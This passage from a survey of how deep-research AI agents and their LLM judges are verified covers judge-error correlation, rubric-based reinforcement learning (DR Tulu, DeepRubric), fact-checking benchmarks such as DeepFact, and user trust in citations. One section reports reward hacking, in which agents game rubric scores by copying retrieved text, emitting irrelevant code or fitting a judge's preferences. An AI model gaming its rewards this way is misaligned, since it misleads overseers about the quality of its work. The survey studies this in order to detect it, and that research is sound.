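Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people, who sometimes disagreed, so some of these errors may be debatable.

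Rewording the prompt or making the models' outputs more random hardly changed the result. Using models from different companies did not fully solve the problem either, because the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judges to check product data, found a larger difference, with a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. At 0.53, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than two independent votes. The SynthAVE panel outperformed each of its members, whereas in Kohli's study the best judge matched or beat the whole panel. Mixing model families can help, but adding another prompt for the same model is unlikely to help much.

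### VerifyAgent: one model in opposing roles

*Beyond Self-Critique* (Eze, 2026) describes debate between copies of one model as "self-critique with theatrics". Its system, VerifyAgent, still uses one model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, but gives it opposing instructions. An Advocate looks for evidence that supports a research claim, a Skeptic looks for flaws and contrary results, and an Arbitrator decides. The Advocate and Skeptic work separately. If their arguments are too similar, each tries again without repeating the other's points. A different, much smaller model then checks whether the quoted evidence supports the claims.

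Eze tested the system on 40 research hypotheses. The opposing instructions made the arguments less alike, with an average similarity of 0.852, compared with 0.918 in an ordinary debate. VerifyAgent also marked 22.0% of claims as contested, compared with 15.4% in the ordinary debate. But Eze had no verified answers to check these labels against, so it is unclear whether the extra disagreement was justified. The average similarity was also still just above 0.85, the level at which the system treats the two roles as too alike.

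The more important result is the "hallucination" rate, which here apparently means the share of evidence links whose quotation strays too far from the claim's topic. It was 21.7% for VerifyAgent and 25.9% for a single model criticising its own work, but with so few hypotheses, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61). Eze didn't test a panel of different models, so the experiment doesn't show whether opposing roles can replace a different model.

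### Marco DeepResearch: the same model with new searches

The evidence in *Marco DeepResearch* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable to self-checking. The team trained an agent with only 8 billion parameters and used the same model to verify its answers. If an answer fails this check, the agent can keep searching and propose other candidates. At the end, the model compares all the candidates and chooses an answer.

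The agent can also delete its working notes and start again when it gets stuck. The researchers measured the restarts separately, so readers can see what the checks added.

| Test | Agent alone | With restarts | With restarts and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, text questions | 61.2% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 75.0% | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| BrowseComp, 200 questions | 17.3% | 23.7% | 32.3% |
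| BrowseComp-ZH | 29.3% | 38.9% | 47.1% |

The checks added 8 to 10 points on every test, while the restarts helped only on some. A model can evidently improve its answers by checking them itself. But as with PANINI-DR, some of the gain may come from extra searching. The researchers didn't try a verifier from another model family, and the tests required only short answers.

### PTAH: a verifier at every stage of a report

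PTAH does write long reports, with images as well as text. In *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave it a verifier for the planning, research and writing stages. The verifier checks whether the plan covers the user's question, whether each researcher's evidence supports the claims, and whether the text and images fit together. If a plan or a set of findings fails, the responsible agent must revise it before work continues. The planner, researchers and verifier all run on Qwen3-32B, and the writer runs on a related model that can process images.

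On the 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench, 87.5% of PTAH's citations supported the claims attached to them, compared with 30.3% without the verifier. The average number of supported citations per report also rose, from 4.8 to 9.6. These averages suggest that unsupported citations fell from about 11 per report to between one and two.

This is the most relevant result for long reports, but several things changed at once. PTAH averaged 12.8 searches per task with the verifier and 5.1 without it. The verifier also caught formatting errors and faulty tool calls, and without it the system finished only 68 of the 100 reports. The lower citation score comes from those 68, so the two scores cover different sets of tasks.

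The judge that scored the citations was a larger Qwen model. If models in a family tend to make the same mistakes, the judge may have accepted some unsupported claims that PTAH's verifier missed. A judge from another family, or a person checking a sample of the citations, could show how much of the improvement remains.

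## DR Tulu: rubrics for training and grading

DeepVerifier gives an answer one overall score, which determines whether the agent tries again. A rubric score is the weighted sum of scores on separate criteria.

A rubric might make a grade easier to inspect, improve the reports of a model trained on it, or reduce false claims. Each effect needs its own evidence, because Wu found that rubric scores can stay the same while reports misattribute claims.

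### From a report to a number

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, calculate the score as:

Score = Σ w<sub>k</sub>J<sub>k</sub> ÷ Σ w<sub>k</sub>, where the second sum includes only positive weights

Here w<sub>k</sub> is the weight of criterion k, and J<sub>k</sub> is the score (0, 0.5 or 1) that an LLM judge gives the answer on that criterion. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, so an answer with that fault loses marks.

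Suppose an agent tells the city council: "In a 2023 pilot, leak sensors cut leakage by 18%. A university trial found an average of 9%. Every utility that installs them saves money." A made-up rubric might score this answer as follows.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the pilot's result as "up to 18%" in older districts | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| States that the manufacturer supplied the pilot's figure | 3 | 0 | 0 |
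| Gives the university trial's average of 9% | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Promises savings to every utility | −2 | 1 | −2 |

The marks add up to 3 and the positive weights to 10, so the score is 0.3. Deleting the last sentence would raise it to 0.5, and naming the manufacturer would add another 0.3. The council can see where the answer lost marks and can argue about the weights.

The judge in DR Tulu's training receives only the question, the answer and one criterion at a time, so it can't check the answer's sources.

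### Criteria that change during training

DR Tulu is an 8-billion-parameter research agent, first released in November 2025 by a team mainly from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. The team started with Qwen3-8B and taught it to search and cite by training it on about 16,000 example runs, most of them by GPT-5. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions.

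About 4,000 of these questions came with criteria. For the rest, software searched the web or scientific papers, and a language model wrote criteria from the results. The search makes the criteria more specific. Models stated a specific fact in 56% of the criteria they wrote after a search, compared with 22% of those they wrote from memory. A vague or invented answer can satisfy "The response should discuss benchmarks" more easily than it can satisfy a criterion that names the benchmarks.

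These criteria stay in place throughout training, and each training step can add more:

1. The agent answers a question eight times.
2. A language model compares the answers and writes up to five new criteria. Some reward a strength that only certain answers have, and others penalise a fault.
3. The judge scores all eight answers on the old and new criteria.
4. Software deletes any added criterion on which every answer scored the same, and keeps up to five that separate the answers best.
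5. Training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

Step 4 saves computation by deleting criteria on which all the answers tie, since these can't help the model tell good answers from bad. But if all eight answers repeat the same false claim, the software will also delete a criterion that penalises that claim.

### A separate reward for citations

The training gives smaller rewards for correct formatting, for making up to three searches, and for citations. DR Tulu cites retrieved passages instead of whole pages, so the judge has a short text to compare with each claim. It decides how far the cited passages support the claim (r = 0, 0.5 or 1) and whether they are relevant (p = 0 or 1). The claim then scores:

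2rp ÷ (r + p)

If the agent wrote "18%" and cited the sentence containing "up to 18%", a careful judge might set r at 0.5 and p at 1, for a score of 0.67. A claim that needs a citation but has none scores 0. The average score over all claims makes up 60% of the citation reward. The other 40% is the share of cited passages that the agent actually retrieved, similar to AI-Q's check of web addresses.

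Shao and colleagues switched this reward off after 650 of 4,000 training steps because it had stopped helping and slowed the training. In a side test up to step 1,300, the average benchmark score was slightly higher without it (61.2 against 60.6), so they credit the rubrics with most of the gains. But they switched the reward back on at step 3,350 because citation quality was falling, so the rubrics alone evidently didn't keep the citations accurate over a long run.

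### Better reports and better citations

The averages below cover four long-answer benchmarks. The citation scores come from one of them, a set of 100 questions about scientific literature. Precision falls when citations don't fit their claims, and recall falls when claims lack adequate support.

| System | Average score | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu before reinforcement learning | 53.9 | 65.3 | 51.6 |
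| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 65.6 | 90.5 | 71.6 |
| OpenAI deep research | 64.9 | 77.4 | 43.1 |
| GPT-5 with search | 65.8 | 67.8 | 45.6 |
| Ai2 ScholarQA with Claude Sonnet | 57.7 | 92.4 | 81.2 |

An answer from DR Tulu cost about a fifth of a cent, compared with $1.80 for OpenAI's agent. Their citation scores aren't quite comparable, because DR Tulu provided the judge with a passage, while OpenAI's agent gave only a web address and the researchers had to download the page.

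Comparing DR Tulu with an earlier version of itself avoids this problem, and the gains of 25 points in precision and 20 in recall are large. They show that the training as a whole improved its sourcing, but not how much the rubrics contributed, because the citation reward targets almost the same thing.

Changing the criteria during training had a modest effect. Training with only the initial criteria lowered the average score by up to 2 points. The method doesn't need a stronger model as judge. When Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, wrote the criteria and judged the answers, DR Tulu gained 4.4 points in 1,000 steps, compared with 5.7 when GPT-4.1 and its smaller version did both jobs.

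### How a model can game a rubric

A model in training learns whatever raises its score. If a criterion asks only that a report mention costs, one empty sentence about costs will satisfy it. Shao and colleagues give the example of an agent that copies retrieved text word for word to raise its citation precision.

Fixed criteria can't penalise a trick that nobody foresaw. In a small experiment, the researchers trained a model on a single request, to write a survey of retrieval-augmented generation. The only initial criterion was that the answer should mention the first paper on the method. Some answers turned into Python code. When the criteria could change, new ones penalised irrelevant code, and the model produced less of it.

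Changing the criteria doesn't entirely prevent gaming. A version of DR Tulu trained without the example runs earned a higher reward in training than the normal version but did much worse on the benchmarks. Shao and colleagues suspect it may have learned the preferences of the training judge, GPT-4.1-mini. New criteria do little to prevent this if the same judge applies them.

### DeepRubric: evidence first, then the question

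Most rubric writers start with a question and work out what a good answer needs. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, June 2026) reverses this order. Its software picks a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers, has a language model divide it into narrower and narrower questions, and keeps only those that retrieved documents can answer. This produces a tree of evidence up to three levels deep.

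A tree about water leaks might branch into detection methods, then acoustic sensors, then trial results. A university trial at the end of that branch would yield the criterion "States that the trial found an average reduction of 9%". The model writes the research question from the same tree, so every criterion should fall within the question's scope.

GPT-5.1 then checked each question and its criteria, dropping 7.9% of the sets and revising almost all the others. The tree seems to matter more than these revisions. After 75 training steps, models averaged 67.1 on three benchmarks with the revised criteria and 65.6 with the unrevised ones, compared with 64.8 for rubrics written from the question alone and 63.3 for those written after a simple search. Shao and colleagues had found that rubrics written after a search did better than those written from the question alone, so a quick search doesn't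 reliably produce better criteria.

DeepRubric keeps its criteria fixed during training. Its agent, based on Qwen3-8B like DR Tulu, averaged 68.3 on three benchmarks after 750 GPU-hours. Zhu, Wei and colleagues compare this with 68.2 for DR Tulu after 9,700 GPU-hours, but that score comes from step 1,900 of DR Tulu's training. The final version's published scores on the same benchmarks average 69.8, after about 27,000 GPU-hours. With twice the training data, DeepRubric reached 69.4.

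GPU-hours also exaggerate the difference, because limits on outside search services slowed DR Tulu's training, while DeepRubric searched local copies. DeepRubric generated about a seventh as many answers in training as DR Tulu had by step 1,900. This is still a large saving, and it suggests that well-founded fixed criteria can provide most of the benefit of changing ones.

### Deep Research as Rubric: research before grading

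In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), Mei, Gu and colleagues still start from the question but research it more thoroughly. An agent searches in several rounds for the facts a good answer should contain, the form it should take and common mistakes. It turns these into yes-or-no checks, and the reward is the unweighted share of checks the answer passes.

All three agents below started from Qwen3-8B. The scores are the ones each team reported for its own agent.

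| Agent | Source of the criteria | Do they change in training? | Training questions | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | Search results and the agent's own answers | Yes | About 9,000 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
| DeepRubric | A tree of evidence | No | 8,864 | 75.2 | 43.6 |
| Deep Research as Rubric | Research by GPT-5 | No | 1,000 | 73.7 | 43.0 |

Mei and colleagues' agent comes close with far fewer questions. They report that it clearly outperformed DR Tulu, but they ran all the agents on a simulated search service, where DR Tulu scored only 67.1 and 35.5. On DeepResearch Bench, DR Tulu scored below its earlier version, while Shao and colleagues found the reverse. The difference between the agents may therefore reflect how well each one worked with the simulated search.

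The researchers also let the model in training write its own rubrics, train on them, and then write new ones. Two or three rounds worked well. They deliberately ran more rounds with a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and its average score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 in the fourth round. Training failed completely in the fifth. The model that wrote each new set of rubrics had been trained on the distortions in the previous set.

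Mei and colleagues tracked the share of extreme rewards (0, or 0.99 and above) and recommend stopping training if this share exceeds both 0.15 and twice its previous value. It rose from 0.054 in the second round to 0.195 in the third, so the rule would have stopped training before the collapse.

### Experts as rubric writers

*DEER* grades finished reports using criteria designed by experts. The criteria comprise 101 items based on 80 professional and academic reporting standards, and a judge scores every report from 1 to 10 on each item. For each of the 50 tasks, an expert also wrote guidance on what an adequate report must contain.

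*DEER* checks facts separately, including those in sentences without a citation. Suppose a report cites the utility's page for the 18% and then states, with no citation, how much water the city would save. The software works out that the second sentence depends on the first and checks the second against the same page. PwC's parser doesn't look for such links. In *DEER*'s best set-up, the checking step scored 91.6 out of 100 on a measure that counts both missed and mistaken verdicts, and cost $3.46 per 1,000 claims.

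The separate check mattered because a judge with only the 101 items would have preferred the report with much worse sourcing. GPT-5 with no web access beat OpenAI's deep research agent on all five dimensions of report quality, for example by 6.2 to 5.3 on sound analysis. But it scored 2.1 on the integrity of its information, compared with 7.1 for the agent.

*DRACO* (2026) includes factual accuracy and citations in the rubric itself, along with depth and presentation. Perplexity built this benchmark from requests to its own research product. According to Harvard's D3 research institute, one expert drafted each rubric, a second revised it, and two more checked it. Between these steps, the developers tested whether a current system could easily score above 90%, a sign that the task or the rubric was too easy. The 100 tasks average 39 criteria each.

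The systems had made the most progress on presentation. Perplexity's agent ranked first in every category, ahead of OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's. However, the benchmark was drawn from Perplexity's own traffic, which may favor its agent. According to Steel.dev, which publishes a leaderboard for *DRACO*, the choice of judge affects the scores more than anything else.

### Do judges agree with people?

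An itemised grade is easy to inspect, but it is only useful if different judges would mark the items in roughly the same way. In *ReportLogic*, Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators which of two reports had the better logic. Pairs of annotators agreed 70% of the time without a rubric, 79% with general definitions of eight aspects of logic, and 82% with criteria written for the two reports being compared.

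*DEER* shows that more detail doesn't always help LLM judges. Its developers compared five of them with experts on 45 reports.

| What the judge received | Correlation with experts | Agreement among the five judges (α) |
|---|---|---|
| A request for an overall grade | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Main dimensions | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Dimensions and 101 items | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Dimensions, items and expert guidance | 0.75 | 0.55 |

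In the agreement column, 1 means perfect agreement. Two experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.81, and the judges with full guidance came fairly close to that. Splitting the grade into 101 items made it more detailed but not more reliable. Reliability improved when an expert explained what to look for in that particular task.

Even with case-specific criteria, ordinary LLM judges in *ReportLogic* agreed with the annotators' preferences at rates mostly between 45 and 75%. A comparison counted as agreement only if the judge chose the annotators' preferred report in both presentation orders. Extra reasoning didn't reliably help. On questions from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell from 74% to 42% in its thinking mode.

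Zhao, Huan and colleagues then tried to mislead the judges by altering 300 reports without changing their logic. The judges often preferred a longer version, and changes in structure and the mere appearance of evidence also swayed some of them.

In other reports, the researchers deliberately damaged the logic, for example by removing the link between the evidence and a conclusion. OpenAI's o3 tended to miss these gaps, apparently because it filled in the missing step itself. An agent trained with such a judge could learn to write long reports that don't explain how the evidence supports the conclusions. Most of the judges tested date from 2025, so newer ones may miss fewer of these gaps.

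### Do rubrics reduce false claims?

Zhu, Wei and colleagues tested whether rubrics can detect factual errors. In each of 750 reports, they replaced three to five facts, such as names and dates, with plausible false ones. Criteria from the evidence trees failed to score the original above the altered version in 46 cases, and criteria written after a simple search failed in 99. A good rubric can therefore penalise false statements, at least when several of them appear together. But the test doesn't measure how many false claims an agent makes after training on the rubric.

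A total score can also hide poor performance on factual criteria. *Dr.Credit* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a strong recent model, scored 71.5 on DeepRubric's test questions with search tools. It scored 90.2 on the logical criteria but only 55.5 on the factual ones. It may have lost some of those marks by leaving facts out rather than getting them wrong.

Good citations don't guarantee the right answer either. On 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, DR Tulu's citations compared well with those of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but those two models' answers included more of the facts experts were looking for. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, reinforcement learning raised the score of an early version of DR Tulu from 75.5% to only 75.9%. The same version gained 7 points on WebWalkerQA, which requires more browsing, so the training may have improved its searching more than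 its accuracy on simple facts.

Other agents score well on content but badly on sources. In *DREAM* (2026), Tongyi DeepResearch ranked second of three open-source agents for factuality, with 55.1, but scored 1.0 for citation integrity because it rarely cited anything. The Gemini agent that invented 13.3% of its web addresses had one of the top quality scores on DeepResearch Bench, according to Rao and colleagues.

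## DeepFact: how reliable the checkers are

Most of the error rates in these audits come from a checker, usually an LLM judge that researchers tested against human labels. If the checker or the labels are wrong, so are the rates. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues measured how often experts make mistakes when they check deep-research reports, and then built a verifier to help them.

### Hidden claims with known answers

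The researchers recruited PhD students in five fields, including public health and control theory, who had all published in their specialties. Each student wrote six research questions, received a deep-research report on each, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. They then judged about 40 claims per report, most of them central to its argument. Students had to pass a hidden test to receive full payment.

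The test consisted of 143 claims mixed in with the others. For 120 of them, the researchers had taken a real sentence from a report and introduced an error of one of three kinds:

- **Collection:** a sentence credits two papers with each other's findings.
- **Analysis:** "one per 1,000 bacterial cells" becomes one in 300.
- **Generalisation:** a trait that was "among the factors" behind students' listening scores becomes the primary factor.

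The other 23 were narrow claims that a model and a person had both confirmed against the cited source.

Working alone, the students correctly judged only 87 of the 143 hidden claims (60.8%). When the researchers later revealed how they had made the claims, the students agreed with the intended answer in 99.3% of cases, so the errors were evidently clear once pointed out.

The 60.8% doesn't measure how accurate experts are on an ordinary mix of claims, because most of the hidden claims were false. A student who rejected every hidden claim would have scored 84%. In at least 33 of the 56 mistakes, the students must have accepted a planted error.

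### Letting a verifier dispute the label

Huang and colleagues then used a procedure they call audit-then-score:

1. A verifier judges every claim in the benchmark.
2. If its verdict differs from the current label, it submits the verdict with its evidence.
3. An expert compares this evidence with the reasons for the current label and decides which is stronger.
4. The researchers update the labels and score the verifier against the new ones.

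| Round | Verifier that the experts reviewed | Hidden claims labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85–86% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% |

The experts were selective in accepting the judgments of the verifier, SmolAgents. The published percentages for round 1 imply that it judged 104 of the 143 claims correctly (73%), so the experts did better after reviewing its work than they or it had done alone. They switched to its verdict in 32 of the 40 cases where it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own in 19 of the 23 cases where they were right and it was wrong.

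No group of experts reviewed the claims a second time without a verifier's help, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the same claims again. The three later rounds together took only about a third of the experts' total time.

### DeepFact-Eval and its cheaper version

DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report to put a claim in context, then searches for relevant documents and summarises them. It also queries each document for details that the summary left out. For the leak sensors, it might check whether 18% was an average or a maximum. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches once more before giving a verdict. The cheaper version checks five or ten related claims together, so they share the same searches.

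All the checkers below used GPT-4.1. The first four are older tools that split text into small facts and compare them with search results. The next two are general-purpose agents that the researchers adapted for checking.

| Checker | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | Negligible |
| FactCheck-GPT | 55.0% | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | Negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | Negligible |
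| SmolAgents | 68.8% | $0.62 |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, five claims at a time | 77.9% | $0.30 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | $1.16 |

About 60% of the test claims were supported, so a program that accepted every claim would have done at least as well as the four older tools. These tools often rejected claims because their searches had failed to find the evidence. GPT-Researcher instead accepted too many claims. It accepted 99% of the supported ones, but a third of all the claims it accepted were unsupported, compared with 14% for DeepFact-Eval.

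With GPT-5, DeepFact-Eval's accuracy rose to 87.2%. At the GPT-4.1 prices, checking a report with 100 claims would cost $116 one claim at a time, or $21 in groups of ten. Both are far more than the few dollars the report may cost to produce.

### Could the benchmark drift toward the verifiers' errors?

DeepFact-Eval helped revise the labels that the researchers then used to score it. An expert had to approve each change, and the hidden claims show that the labels improved overall. But the procedure sends a claim to an expert only when the verifier disagrees with the label, so it can't catch an error that both share. In round 1, the expert and the agent were both wrong about 16 hidden claims, and all 16 labels stayed wrong.

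A later verifier can correct such a label only if it doesn't make the same mistake. All three verifiers in these rounds ran on OpenAI models, and related models tend to make similar errors. The competing checkers also had no chance to dispute the labels, because none of them beat DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims. If one of them was right where DeepFact-Eval and the label were both wrong, its answer was scored as an error.

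The same problem affects a test on SciFact, an older set of scientific claims. DeepFact-Eval agreed with 84.6% of SciFact's labels. After experts re-examined the disagreements, Huang and colleagues raised DeepFact-Eval's estimated accuracy to 94.7%. Some of SciFact's labels did look wrong, but re-examining only the disagreements cannot lower the score.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge the risk of drift. They plan to let agents do most of the future auditing, while tracking accuracy on the hidden claims and bringing experts back once updates have changed more than 5% of the labels. This should catch a general decline, but it may miss drift on subtler mistakes because most of the hidden claims contain planted errors. A better safeguard would be to have new experts check a random sample of claims on which the label and the verifiers agree, without seeing any verdicts. So far there is no evidence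 that the benchmark has drifted, but the published checks couldn't rule it out.

### What an automated refutation is worth

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) reports an audit of every refutation a verifier made in a medical test. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answers into claims and checked each one against passages from European treatment guidelines. Over three runs with four search methods, it refuted 606 claims on its first pass.

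| What the audit found | Refutations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination: the claim contradicts the guidelines | 284 | 47% |
| Verifier error: the claim agrees with the guidelines | 235 | 39% |
| The claim is correct according to another source, and the guidelines don't directly contradict it | 50 | 8% |
| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Many of these were repeats. Of the 160 distinct claims behind them, only 59 (37%) were true hallucinations.

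A study that relied on the verifier would report 606 hallucinations instead of 284, or 2.1 times as many. But the verifier also missed some hallucinations. A physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts. From this sample, Masimov and colleagues estimate that about 450 of the 14,274 accepted claims (3.2%) were wrong, with a plausible range of 95 to 963.

To correct a reported hallucination rate, a researcher needs to allow for both kinds of mistake:

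Actual rate = (share refuted × share of refutations that are right) + (share accepted × share of accepted claims that are wrong)

The verifier refuted 4.1% of the claims it either refuted or accepted, so the estimate is:

(4.1% × 0.47) + (95.9% × 0.032) ≈ 5.0%

The reported rate of 4.1% is close to this only because the false alarms and misses happen to almost cancel out, which wouldn't be true for every model. These figures imply that the verifier caught about 39% of the wrong claims and refuted about 2.3% of the others. With the same error rates, it would report 3.2% for a model that got only 2.5% of its claims wrong, so halving the actual rate would reduce the reported rate by only about a fifth. A model that made no mistakes would still have a reported rate of 2.3%.

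False alarms can also damage the answers. The system rewrote claims that the verifier refuted, and these rewrites introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors that the verifier still flagged in the final answers. Masimov and colleagues report genuine errors in 1.7% of final answers, but that figure excludes errors in claims the verifier had accepted. They estimate that the first drafts contained about one such error for every four answers.

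A second model helped somewhat. GPT-5.4 agreed with 82% of the verifier's correct refutations, but also with 48% of its mistaken ones. When both models refuted a claim, they were right 61% of the time, compared with 47% for the verifier alone. Among the accepted claims in the physician's sample, three of the 11 that GPT-5.4 disputed were wrong, compared with two of the other 89. A person with limited time could therefore start with the claims the models disagree on.

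One physician provided the medical judgments, and all the models that wrote or checked the answers came from OpenAI, so the rates may differ elsewhere. Audits of deep-research reports need their own measurements of both kinds of mistake.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Researchers often test a checker by planting errors, because they then know the right answers. *ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) does this with a system of 30 agents that writes a scientific paper from a study's code and results. One agent compares each citation with the cited paper's abstract, and another compares the generated paper's claims with a ledger of what the data support.

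The researchers took a finished paper, changed five citations to papers that didn't support the sentences citing them, and exaggerated six claims. One exaggerated claim extended a result from one dataset to two. The agents found all 11 errors in each of three runs. They raised no false alarms about the untouched citations and only two about the untouched claims.

The checkers did worse on errors that had arisen naturally. Two people checked five finished papers, two by ScientistCrew and three by a single agent, and found five sentences that claimed too much. The claim-checking agent caught three of them, but also flagged 24 of the 173 sentences that the people had accepted. It missed a sentence in one paper saying that mislabelled data lowers the accuracy of "linear classifiers", although the study had tested only one kind, logistic regression. The agent accepted the broader wording because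 it matched the sentence to a correct claim about logistic regression in the ledger.

Nguyen and Bagci then added to the ledger a list of things the study hadn't tested. With this change, the agent caught four of the five sentences and flagged 21 of the acceptable ones. But they wrote the new rules after seeing these errors, so the improvement may not carry over to other papers.

Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers tend to plant clear errors so they can be sure the claims are wrong, whereas a natural overstatement can sound like a fair summary. Natural errors in a finished paper have also survived the system's own checks, so they are more likely to be the kind those checks miss.

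These numbers are too small to prove that natural errors are harder to find than planted ones. If both kinds were equally hard to find, both misses would still fall among the five natural errors about 8% of the time. The cardiology audit is stronger evidence that natural errors are hard to find. The verifier caught only 36 to 41% of the 59 confirmed hallucinations in any one run, and two-thirds of them were near misses, such as a slightly wrong threshold or an overly strong recommendation. However, *DeepFact*'s results show that planted errors can still be hard for people to notice.

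### Do citations and highlights help people check?

Controlled studies of this question are scarce, and most tested short answers instead of long research reports. In the most informative one, *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), Irons, Cooper and colleagues asked 162 people to judge AI-generated answers about three articles on threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw three relevant paragraphs, and a third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

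The last column of the table is an estimate from the published averages.

| What people saw | Time per answer | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 86% | 72% | About 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83% | 65% | About 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 81% | 87% | About 41% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but people who read the AI explanations missed far more errors. Their overall accuracy was close to the others' because most of the answers were right and they accepted nearly all of those. The explanations were also biased, since Irons and colleagues had asked the model to justify each answer. The explanations would still rank first if audit effort were measured only in minutes.

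The paragraphs saved time without a clear loss of accuracy. For answers that summarised or listed several points, people did somewhat better with the full article than with the paragraphs, but the difference wasn't significant. This matters for research reports, which contain many such claims.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, an older study from 2023, found a similar pattern. People who read ChatGPT's explanations judged 87% of claims correctly when the explanation was right and 35% when it was wrong. With retrieved passages, accuracy on the same two groups of claims was 79% and 54%.

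Highlights can also mislead. *HoT* (2025) has a model highlight the facts it used from the question. The highlights cut checking time by nearly 25% and helped people recognise correct answers (84% against 79%). But people did worse on incorrect answers, judging only 55% of them correctly.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed search answers to 4,927 people in the United States and found that adding links raised trust by about the same amount whether or not the links were valid. People given links also clicked more and spent more time on the results, so links don't necessarily discourage checking. But those who trusted the AI more spent less time on its answers.

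In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions. They checked a citation in only 9.8% of the answers that had any, and "checking" meant moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address. People trusted answers more when they had citations, and more when the citations were relevant than when they were random. People who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less, but they may have checked because they already had doubts.

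There is even less evidence on fuller source trails. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people said the supporting passages the system selected contained the right amount of information 82% of the time. Without such passages, they often went back to searching for keywords. Martin-Boyle and colleagues came closest to testing a source trail in their NASA study, but they measured how much text the researchers changed, not whether the changes removed errors.
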